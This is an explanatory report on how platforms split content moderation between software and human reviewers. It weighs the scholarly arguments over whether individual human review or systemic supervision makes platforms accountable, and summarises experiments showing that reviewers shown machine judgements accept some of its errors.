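# Human review of automated content moderation: does it make platforms accountable?

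## How platforms divide moderation between machines and people

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and accounts may stay on an online platform, and removing or restricting those that break its rules. On the largest platforms, machines do most of this work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes down millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically. For most kinds of violation, its software finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user complains, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Human reviewers, who usually work for the platform or a contractor, decide many of the remaining cases.

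Platforms came to divide moderation between machines and people because of the volume of material users post. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, to a few hundred Facebook viewers. Within 24 hours users had tried to upload copies at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook's software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), take the episode as evidence that automation has become necessary, but they also argue that it makes an already secretive practice harder to audit, complicates questions of fairness between groups, and hides political choices about speech behind a technical process. Software also misreads context, such as whether someone is using a slur as an attack or as a word of self-empowerment.

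Platforms and lawmakers both offered human review as the answer to concerns about automation. In 2020, when the pandemic had sped up automation, a Facebook product manager told reporters that all violations "still receive some substantial human review" (VentureBeat, *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*). European data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Civil society groups asked for something slightly different. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, wanted automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal, and *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) restates that position. These positions all rest on the expectation that a person can weigh context, give reasons and take responsibility where software cannot.

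### The path of one post

Suppose a user uploads a video of an armed group attacking a village, with a caption that names the attackers and calls for their prosecution. The platform bans terrorist propaganda but lets people document and condemn violence.

Software first compares the video with material that the platform has already judged. It converts the video into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for a match among the hashes of banned files. As Gorwa and colleagues explain, moderation needs perceptual hashes, which encode features that people notice, such as corners in an image or sound frequencies over time, so that a cropped or recoloured copy still produces a similar string. The hashes that protect software downloads from tampering would not work, because changing one pixel changes the whole string and a watermark would be enough to escape detection.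 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft built a shared database of perceptual hashes for terrorist material, and Facebook added about 800 versions of the Christchurch video to it.

A match shows only that the footage is the same, and the person posting it may have a different purpose. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide for professionals in this field, gives the example of a human rights group documenting war crimes, which may post the same clip that a terrorist group uses as propaganda. If the attackers published the village footage first, the platform may remove the user's video at this stage. That removal would be wrongful because the video did not break the rule the platform applied.

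If nothing matches, the video goes to a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people to estimate how likely a new item is to break a rule. Older classifiers return little more than a score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives an instruction, the text of the policy and the content. It returns a label (violation or not), a probability *p* that the content violates the policy, and a written rationale. The operator tunes a threshold *τ*, a number between 0 and 1, on examples whose correct answers are known, and then compares *p* with it. Raising *τ* generally increases the share of removed posts that broke the rule (higher precision), but the system also misses more of the posts that did (lower recall).

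According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) says the software may remove a post when it predicts a violation with near certainty, and ranks the post for human review when the prediction is less certain. In effect, there are two thresholds. If these were 0.95 and 0.60, to use invented values, a score of 0.97 would remove the village video before any reviewer saw it. A score of 0.80 would produce an automated flag, a signal that the item probably breaks a rule, and place the video in a queue for review. With a score of 0.40, the video would stay up.

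Setting those thresholds is a business decision about which mistakes to tolerate. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before a takedown (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). The dividing line between machine and human review need not be a fixed score. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes a second model trained to estimate when a language model's moderation output is trustworthy, using the probabilities behind the output and indicators of why the language model was uncertain. Risky cases go to a person and the rest stay automated. Across several commercial and open models, this method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing estimates of uncertainty. As with every design of this type,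 however, nobody reviews the decision when the software is confident but wrong.

Meta ranks queued posts by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to violate a rule, rather than in order of arrival. Its software routes each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Reviewers work through an assigned list, sometimes with added context such as a note on how different groups use a word, and can pass hard cases to specialists. Some high-impact content gets a further layer of review, which Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* presents as a response to false positives, which the company admits occur.

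Users can also report a post, including one that the software scored as harmless, but a person won't necessarily review the report. Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on reports, many of them about trivial or plainly permitted content. Now, if the software can analyse the reported item, it acts or declines to act without human review.

If the platform removes the video, it usually notifies the user and offers an appeal. European Union law requires it to give reasons and provide a complaints process that is not fully automated. The appeal may be the first time a person reviews the video.

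Reviewers' decisions also serve as training data. Reviewers mark which policy a post violated, and these labels help refine the models that search for similar content, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A single correction can therefore improve or worsen thousands of later decisions, depending on how carefully it was made. If reviewers tend to agree with whatever the software proposed, their labels will mostly train the next model to repeat the last one's decisions.

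### How the machine shapes the reviewer's work

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that before a moderator does anything, automated systems have already determined which posts count as suspect and which of those to remove at once instead of passing on. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could correct only the errors that reach the queue. That reviewer would not see the village video that scored 0.97 unless its owner appealed, or a threatening message that scored 0.10 and that nobody reported.

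Ranking matters almost as much, because reviewers have limited hours. Putting severe and viral posts first is a sensible way to prevent harm, but a mistake affecting a small account, in a post few people have seen, may wait a long time for review.

Language models can influence reviewers more directly by suggesting an answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes them as triage assistants that highlight the relevant policy clauses for a reviewer and, in hard cases, offer reasons. This saves the reviewer from searching through a complicated rulebook. But a reviewer who opens the village video and finds the clause on terrorist propaganda already highlighted may never consider the exception for documenting violence.

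### In the loop, on the loop, in command

"Human oversight" can refer to different jobs. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists three approaches. A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions, as a reviewer does when ruling on a queued post. A human on the loop watches the system run and intervenes when it goes wrong, as an engineer does when raising a threshold because wrongful removals are climbing. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, for instance whether software may remove hate speech without asking anyone, and answers for its wider effects.

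A large platform usually has people in all of these positions, so saying that humans are involved explains very little. Most automatic removals take effect without a person approving them, though someone may be monitoring the system. The division of work is also changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, leaves people mainly with writing policy, evaluating models and making a limited set of high-impact decisions.

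### What accountability requires

People often use the word "accountability" too loosely in public debate. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The consequences can be fines, lost reputation, or the forum blocking or amending the actor's decision.

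Under this definition, neither publishing statistics nor putting a human in control is enough for accountability, though both can be mistaken for it. Published statistics do not by themselves subject anyone to scrutiny by a particular forum. An executive who sets every threshold in a moderation system may never have to justify a choice to an outsider.

Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his elements of accountability also apply to platforms and yield three tests for a combined system. The first is correction, meaning whether the process finds wrongful removals and reverses them. This test comes from the forum's power to judge and amend. The second is reasons and a hearing, meaning whether users learn why their posts came down and can reply to someone who will consider the answer. It comes from the duty to explain and the forum's right to ask questions. The third is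 whether an identifiable party answers for the result, since accountability requires an actor who faces consequences.

A platform can correct an error without explaining it, for example by quietly restoring a post. Human reviewers do not always give reasons either. In one case, two Meta reviewers wrongly removed a post despite an exception for reporting on dangerous organisations. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it created to hear selected appeals, that it could not explain why, and that moderators did not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation.

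The test of who answers is the hardest to apply because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. One removal may involve the reviewer, the contractor who employs the reviewer, the team that trained the classifier, the manager who chose the threshold and the people who wrote the policy. One of Bovens's remedies is to treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that the forum does not have to untangle individual contributions. Applied to moderation, that would make the platform answerable whether a person or a program made the mistake. Accountability would still require a forum with some power over the platform, and an individual user rarely has any.

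### What counts as synergy

Descriptions of combined systems often say that people and technology work together, each contributing what it does best. In a loose sense, this is true of any shared process. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes synergy in the strict sense, where the combination performs better than either the human or the AI alone, from augmentation, where it only performs better than the human alone.

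Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between the standards with two tasks from one earlier experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which counts as synergy because the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

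The bird result is not typical. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an update in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, used 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better performer, though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison. These averages cover many kinds of work besides moderation and vary widely between studies, so they do not establish how a particular review team performs. But they are a reason to require evidence before assuming that adding a reviewer to a good classifier makes its decisions more accurate.

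How the work is split may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does when the screen shows a suggested answer. A division of labour would instead send clear cases to software and doubtful ones to people. The 2026 analysis associates this arrangement with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparison is exploratory and does not establish cause. Even a system with proven synergy would pass only the test of correction, because accuracy doesn't give users reasons for a decision or anyone to hold responsible.

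## Arguments over whether a human reviewer makes a platform accountable

Some lawyers and campaigners want individual review, in which a person re-examines each contested decision. They expect reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, but they also want users to get reasons and a hearing. This second argument would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than reviewers.

A 2026 decision by the Oversight Board illustrates the difference. Meta had banned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers over threatening posts about a journalist. The Board agreed with the ban but raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. The Board had received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had never learned why they lost their accounts, or that no human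 seemed to have taken part even in their appeals. The comments show that users object to how a platform treated them as well as to the result, but they don't show how common the experience is, because people with grievances are the most likely to comment.

### The case for individual review

In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori bases the argument on administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions about individuals. Platforms are private companies, but Fischman-Afori argues that their power over speech calls for similar protections: reasons the user can understand, review by a person with real discretion, and a chance for the user to respond.

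A user cannot properly contest a decision that nobody has explained, and Fischman-Afori doubts that automated systems can give reasons for theirs. A classifier estimates how closely a post resembles past violations but does not weigh the circumstances of that particular post. Language models have weakened this objection because they can return a written rationale with each label, which users could read. But a fluent rationale may not describe what produced the label, and a user who finds a mistake in it still needs a person to report it to.

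The demand for real discretion comes from a long-standing rule that officials may adopt a policy but must stay willing to depart from it when a case calls for an exception. Fischman-Afori fears that an automated appeal would repeat the flaw behind the original decision. Software that removed the village video because the footage matched known propaganda would find the same match on appeal. A human reviewer could read the caption calling for the attackers' prosecution and apply the exception for condemning violence. At a hearing, the uploader could also tell the reviewer who filmed the attack and why the footage matters.

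Civil society groups hold a similar position. Under the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that advocates and academics first published in 2018, someone who took no part in the original decision should review each appeal. A 2021 revision added that companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process, and York and McSherry repeat this condition. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation called for human moderators to decide appeals promptly and for users to be able to supply context. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, notes that human rights bodies also regard how platforms use automation in moderation as a human rights matter.

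Supporters of individual review acknowledge that it can harm the reviewers. The EFF describes mistakes about language, culture and identity as a predictable result of automating such judgements at scale. But it also credits automation with sparing moderators some horrific material, which they often review for little pay and with serious harm to their mental health. A right to a human appeal means that someone has to view such material, such as footage of an attack on a village, when a decision about it is appealed.

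### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to achieve. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a human might play in an automated decision. They wrote about automated decisions in general, from medicine to warfare, and did not use the three tests of accountability. Still, most of the roles could help a platform meet at least one of those tests.

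| Role | What the person does | Test the role could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, allows for special circumstances, counters bias | Correction |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it malfunctions | Correction, for many posts at once |
| Justificatory | Supplies reasons for the decision | Reasons and a hearing |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the people affected | Reasons and a hearing, if someone really listens |
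| Accountability | Bears liability or blame | An answerable party, though perhaps the wrong one |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that someone acted, or represents human values | None by itself |
| Friction | Slows down the process | Correction, if the delay leaves time to check |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | None |
| Interface | Connects users with the system | Reasons and a hearing |

One person can fill several roles, but filling one well does not guarantee filling the others. A support agent who explains a policy fills the interface role but cannot correct a mistake without the power to restore a post. Roles can also conflict with other aims. The village video needs a reviewer who can correct for circumstances, because the software matched it correctly and only the context made removal wrong. But Crootof and colleagues warn that when individual exceptions become the default, a system loses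 the fairness of treating like cases alike. Thousands of reviewers with the discretion that Fischman-Afori wants could easily reach different answers about the same clip.

Their example of missing correction comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS accused claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole improvement. Even with human review, a process in which 44% of accusations are wrong would fail any reasonable test of correction.

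Crootof and colleagues blame such disappointments partly on what they call the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists, dating from 1951, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software handles context badly and people handle it well, so they add a person, but they overlook how automation changes that person's job. Someone who once made the decisions now has to watch for occasional errors among mostly correct decisions, and people are poor at staying alert for long periods.

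### When the reviewer only confirms

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes the extreme case as quasi-automation, in which a person formally makes the decision but in practice only rubber-stamps the machine's proposal. Wagner found versions of it in self-driving cars, police searches of airline passengers and Facebook's moderation.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising it. Four concern working conditions: how much time the person has, how qualified they are, how much support they get, and whether they must adapt to the system or the system serves them. Two concern power over the outcome. The person needs all the relevant information, and they need the authority to change the decision and must use it regularly. The last criterion is legal liability. The more liability a job places on the person, the more likely it is that they are there to take the blame if the system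 fails.

In Wagner's account, social media reviewers did badly on most of these criteria. They typically had a few seconds for each item. Some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour, too little to attract people with legal or technical qualifications. Software chose which complaints they saw, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner concludes that Facebook employed them partly to give an impression of human agency where very little existed.

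The evidence for that motive is thin. Wagner relied on press reports, earlier research on moderators and reports described in the article as anecdotal, and acknowledges that reviewers may have been doing work that software could not yet do. Conditions may also have changed since 2019. The description of the job is better supported than the explanation of why it existed. That description is enough to raise doubts about whether reviewers can correct mistakes, because a reviewer with a few seconds for the village video may not get as far as the caption.

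The criterion that reviewers regularly change decisions is hard to apply. Suppose 98 of every 100 automated flags are right. A perfect reviewer would overturn only two, which could look like rubber-stamping, and a careless reviewer who overturned two at random would look equally independent. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to know which flags were wrong and count how many of those each reviewer overturned.

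Some European data protection safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so a company might use quasi-automation to avoid them, by adding a person who changes nothing. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2017 with guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Wagner would go further and apply the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems. Companies would then have a reason to give reviewers more time and training, since adding a token reviewer would no longer let them avoid those rules.

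### Who takes the blame

A person can be held responsible for a system they have little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

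One example, described by Crootof and colleagues, is the 2017 collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*. The ship's navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this switched off several safeguards. Two helmsmen then lost track of which station controlled the steering, because the screen displayed that information in very small type. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced known consequences, and the Navy committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

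Moderation differs in that users rarely learn who reviewed their posts, so they cannot blame a reviewer by name. A platform can still attribute a wrongful removal to "human error" and retrain or dismiss the reviewer, while the people who set the time limit and designed the screen change nothing. The platform would then appear to meet the test of who answers, although the wrong party would be answering. Wagner's alternative comes from aviation, where EU rules protect front-line staff from punishment for decisions that match their training and experience, though not for gross negligence. The rules aim to let people report mistakes so that the organisation can fix the causes. Treating the platform as the responsible actor, as Bovens suggested for organisations in general, would have a similar effect.

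Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight often lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them, according to a summary by Crootof and colleagues. An agency that might otherwise have to prove that a tool works can instead promise that a person will check it. Green therefore proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which institutions rather than individual operators scrutinise the use of algorithms.

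This argument applies only partly to platforms. A government agency can often decline to use a risk score, but a large platform cannot realistically moderate without automation. The promise of human review may therefore affect how much a platform automates, but not whether it does. A company that wants to lower the threshold for automatic removal can point critics to its appeal process, whether or not appeals catch the extra mistakes.

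### Supervising the system instead

Wagner wants to fix weak human review by improving it. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reformers should focus elsewhere, because the most important decisions happen before any individual case exists. According to Douek, lawmakers and scholars have pictured moderation as a kind of court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users appeal against the results. This makes more appeal rights look like the way to make platforms accountable, but Douek calls the outcome "accountability theatre".

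Part of her argument concerns error. In Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*|

Douek has argued that enforcement at this scale is a matter of probability and will always involve mistakes. The useful question is which mistakes to prefer. She told Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show* that Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic also caught volunteers who were making masks. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks, and restoring one volunteer's post does not change that trade-off.

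A reviewer who sees only the appealed post and the rule would also miss decisions that no single post reveals. For example, a platform may remove a group of accounts for jointly harassing someone, although each message looks harmless alone, or a company's lobbyists may have interfered with how it enforced a rule.

Douek's third concern is who appeals. In one quarterly report, the Oversight Board counted about 20 appeals to restore a user's own content for every appeal to remove someone else's. Douek sees no reason to believe that Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. The ratio is good evidence that appeals are a skewed sample of a platform's errors. It is weaker evidence against appeals as a remedy for wrongful removal, since most appeals come from people whose posts the platform removed.

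Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, apply this thinking to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. They favour systemic supervision, in which qualified staff test samples of decisions and correct the system that produced them. They argue that having a person glance at every complaint would be impractical, given that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They argue it would also make review worse. Moderators already work to demanding quotas and people tend to defer to software (automation bias), so more complaints per reviewer would probably mean more rubber-stamping.

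How impractical it would be depends on how many users appeal and how long each review takes. If users contested 1% of those YouTube removals and each review took a minute, YouTube would need about 400 full-time reviewers. If users contested 10% and each review took ten minutes, it would need about 40,000, well over twice the 15,000 moderators that Griffin and Stallman report for Facebook. These rates are invented, but they show that the objection is strongest against the careful review that Fischman-Afori and Wagner want. One-minute reviews would be much easier to staff but would achieve much less.

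Griffin and Stallman also reject the argument from dignity. They do not think it shows respect for anyone to let users demand that a badly paid worker on another continent look briefly at their posts. They see little need for reviewers to serve as the accountable party, because the Act already makes platforms liable and puts them under the supervision of regulators.

They base their reading of the law on Article 20(6), which requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". They take supervision to mean overseeing the process, which need not include examining each complaint. Recital 58, an introductory passage of the Act, supports them, since it attaches human review to complaint-handling "systems". The article also forbids decisions based "solely" on automated means, which is less helpful to them. If software rejects a complaint and no person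 sees it, one could argue that the decision was solely automated, however well staff supervise the software. Fischman-Afori nevertheless reads the article much as they do, as requiring human discretion only at the supervisory level, and regards this as a failure to protect individual rights.

Both sides also draw on administrative law. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Douek's draft recommends learning from administrative law instead of from the courts. Douek takes from the field the idea of designing institutions that make huge numbers of decisions well, while Fischman-Afori draws on it for the rights of the person a decision affects.

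### Whether a better system is enough

Kate Klonick, whose research helped establish the study of platform moderation, replied to Douek in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*. Much of the reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023), disputes Douek's account of earlier scholarship. Klonick argues that researchers had described moderation as a complex system for years, and that Douek based the supposed "standard picture" on eight works without explaining the choice. The dispute matters for academic credit but has little bearing on whether appeals make platforms accountable.

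Klonick's more important objection here is that individual decisions are parts of the system, so a systemic approach should include them. Klonick warns that setting individual and systemic approaches against each other could undo procedural protections that advocates took years to win. Klonick accepts that appeals often come too late and offer too little, but does not see how removing them would help. Douek's position leaves some room for this objection, since she accepts that individual errors can be early signs of a systemic failure.

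Complaints can reveal faults that samples miss. Suppose a classifier misreads a phrase in a minority language, causing one in every 10,000 removals. A random sample of 1,000 removals would have about a one-in-ten chance of including any of these cases, whereas a few users who recognise the mistake could report it immediately. A random sample is much better for estimating the overall error rate, because it does not depend on who chooses to complain. Hughes (2026) claims in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that individual disputes are already revealing recurring problems in moderation. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles such disputes, and so has an interest in their value, but it is plausible that disputes can reveal problems in this way.

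Douek proposes that a government agency oversee platforms' plans and audits, with attention to the quality of moderation. Klonick considers it dangerous to let a government enforce a standard as undefined as "quality" over its citizens' speech. But if a platform's own staff review the samples and report only to its managers, that is quality control rather than accountability, which under Bovens's definition requires a forum that can question the platform and impose consequences. Supporters of systemic supervision therefore have to find an outside body that can challenge a platform without becoming a censor.

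Even excellent supervision leaves people whom a platform has already wronged without a remedy. Suppose a hypothetical platform removes a million posts a month, 50,000 of them wrongly. Supervision that cut these errors by a fifth would spare 10,000 people. If instead one in ten of those affected appealed and reviewers reversed half of the decisions, individual review would restore 2,500 posts. Supervision does four times as much good in this example, and a platform with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer it. But 40,000 people would still have lost their posts wrongly, and the lower error rate would not restore those posts or give their owners a hearing.

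Fischman-Afori makes a related criticism of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets standards for the makers and operators of AI systems, as product safety law does for products. Safer systems are valuable, but people harmed by one still want a remedy, and the Act gives the people affected almost no rights of their own.

The two camps are closer in practice than in principle, because both make exceptions for serious cases. Griffin and Stallman would let most people who lose a whole account appeal to a human. Fischman-Afori considers human review necessary at least when a removal affects an important interest, such as political speech. But they would treat the village video differently. Under Fischman-Afori's standard, its uploader would probably get a human hearing, because the video concerns a political crime. Under Griffin and Stallman's approach, the removal of a single video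 would not normally qualify for a human appeal, and a person might see the video only if it fell into a sample.

### What the arguments assume about the facts

Much of the disagreement depends on testable claims. Individual review corrects errors only if reviewers notice them after seeing the machine's judgement. Wagner expects time pressure and poor conditions to prevent this, and Griffin and Stallman add automation bias as another obstacle. Researchers can deliberately show people incorrect flags to measure how often they accept them, and whether more time or better information helps.

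Supporters of human appeals also assume that people judge contested posts better than software does. Douek asked for data on this in 2022. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Meta's newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average in the company's tests, but that employees said the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both can be true, because an average over all content is weak evidence of how well software handles the unusual cases in which a user has context to offer. The relevant comparison is therefore between people and software on appeals.

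The arguments from dignity and legitimacy assume that users care who decides. Perhaps users mainly want a clear explanation and a chance to reply, and software that provided both might satisfy them. Experiments can test this by varying the decision-maker and the explanation separately. The results would not settle whether a platform owes people a human hearing, because users can feel fairly treated even when the platform ignores them.

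Individual review also depends on users appealing. If most wrongly treated users never appeal, reviewers could reverse a high share of the decisions they see and still leave most errors in place. Evaluating review through appeal statistics therefore also requires an independent estimate of how many removals were wrong.

Systemic supervision works only if staff find the important errors in their samples and the platform changes its models or thresholds in response, even when this costs money. Errors then have to become less common among the groups that suffered most from them, as well as on average. Supporters have argued for these assumptions more than they have tested them. If the platform keeps its samples and findings private, outsiders cannot check whether any of this has happened.

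## Experiments on reviewers who are shown the machine's judgement

It is hard to measure whether reviewers on a working platform notice the machine's mistakes, because nobody has a full list of the wrong flags. In an experiment, researchers decide the correct answers beforehand and count how many of the machine's mistakes participants accept.

### How to measure automation bias

Such an experiment needs at least two conditions, one in which people judge posts unaided and one in which they judge comparable posts with the machine's output on the screen. Without the unaided condition, researchers might blame the software for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that non-professional moderators quite often change their opinion of a post over time without any new information.

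Researchers then need to separate the posts that the machine judged correctly from those it judged wrongly. A rise in agreement with the machine means little by itself, since people may be taking good advice or may have stopped checking. If the reliance is useful, accuracy rises on the posts where the machine is right. Automation bias shows up as a fall in accuracy on the posts where it is wrong. The overall effect depends on both:

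change in accuracy = *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

Here *a* is the share of posts that the machine judges correctly, *G* is the reviewers' gain in accuracy on those posts, and *L* is their loss on the rest.

Suppose that unaided reviewers are right about 80% of the posts that the machine gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, and that these figures become 95% and 50% when they see its output. *G* is then 15 points and *L* is 20. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewers' overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90.5%, and a platform could reasonably call the tool a success. But the reviewers now catch only 50% of the machine's errors, down from 70%, and correcting those errors is a large part of the reason for having reviewers. If the machine were right less than about 57% of the time, seeing its output would lower the reviewers' overall accuracy as well.

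### Predictions, highlights and written explanations

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) focused their experiment on the machine's errors. They recruited 480 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and showed each one 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants chose one of four ranges to predict what share of people would find each comment toxic. To establish the correct answers, the researchers had first asked 108 other crowdworkers for their own opinions, with 54 people judging each comment.

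The classifier was a recurrent neural network, a design that predates today's language models. It put 86% of comments in the whole dataset in the right range. The researchers picked many comments that it got wrong, so that participants would have plenty of mistakes to find. On the selected comments, it matched the newly collected answers only 37.5% of the time.

Participants who could not see the classifier's prediction matched it on 43.2% of comments, compared with 53.5% for those who could. The group shown the predictions had moved towards a classifier that was wrong more often than people working unaided. This group's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 54.4% for the unaided group, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so they had probably adopted some of the classifier's correct predictions along with the wrong ones. They also took longer, at 11.9 seconds per comment instead of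 10.2.

Some participants also saw highlights on the words and phrases behind the prediction. Their accuracy and agreement with the classifier were almost exactly the same as with the prediction alone, although in theory highlights should expose a mistake, for example by showing that the classifier had reacted to a swear word in a friendly message. Highlighting only the most toxic passage, or only individual toxic words, worked no better. Highlights did bring the time per comment back down to about ten seconds.

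Participants who saw highlights without a prediction underestimated toxicity in 35.3% of their judgements, compared with 27.6% in the unaided group, and overestimated it less often. One possible reason is that the classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it rated as harmless. Participants may have taken this to mean that a comment was safe, although it showed only that the software had found nothing.

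Highlights can mark only the words in a post, but a written explanation can spell out what the post implies. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations on 454 crowdworkers. Each judged 30 posts, of which 10 were easy, 10 were subtly toxic and 10 looked toxic but were harmless. Some workers had no help. Others saw either the name of the group that the post targeted, an explanation from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, several generations behind current models), or an explanation that the researchers had written.

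Participants were considerably more accurate when the explanations were better. On the subtly toxic posts, they were right 64.1% of the time with the researchers' explanations, all of which were correct, and 56.4% of the time with the model's explanations, only 60% of which were correct. It is less clear whether the model's explanations helped compared with having none. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points on these posts, but the figures in the body put unaided accuracy at about 57%, which would mean there was no gain.

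An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. About 60% of unaided participants failed to flag one post containing a stereotype about transgender people, and the model's explanation raised the share who caught it by 20.5 points. For another post, which was implicitly toxic, the model's explanation described it as harmless. Only 39.8% of participants who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of unaided participants. The researchers chose these two posts as illustrations, so the results do not give average values for *G* and *L*, but they show that a fluent explanation can mislead people about as much as it can help them.

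People who read the model's explanations were also right less often (77.4% of the time) than the verdicts those explanations implied, which were correct for 25 of the 30 posts, or 83.3%. The explanations raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Showing participants only the name of the targeted group added roughly as much time without improving accuracy, and more of these participants found the task mentally demanding.

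### One suggestion or several arguments

Most of these designs give people a single answer and reasons to believe it. An alternative is to present arguments for and against several answers and let people choose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, acted as users reporting illegal content, who must explain under EU law why the content is illegal. The task resembles a reviewer's job of deciding which rule, if any, a post broke.

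Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the relevant provision of German law. A third had no assistance, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers planted errors so that, for everyone with assistance, the software was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

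When the software was right, people shown a single suggestion chose the correct provision 86.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for people shown arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software was wrong, people shown a single suggestion were correct 46.0% of the time, and people shown both sides 74.0%. Those shown both sides did better even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the strongest arguments and had often given the alternatives only weak or placeholder ones.

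If these figures held elsewhere, a single suggestion would produce more accurate reports than the arguments only where the software was right more than about 86% of the time. The single suggestion was also somewhat faster, with a median of 204 seconds when the software was right, against 236 seconds for the arguments. A platform with a very accurate model might therefore prefer single suggestions, but its reviewers would then be worst at noticing errors where nobody else was likely to notice them.

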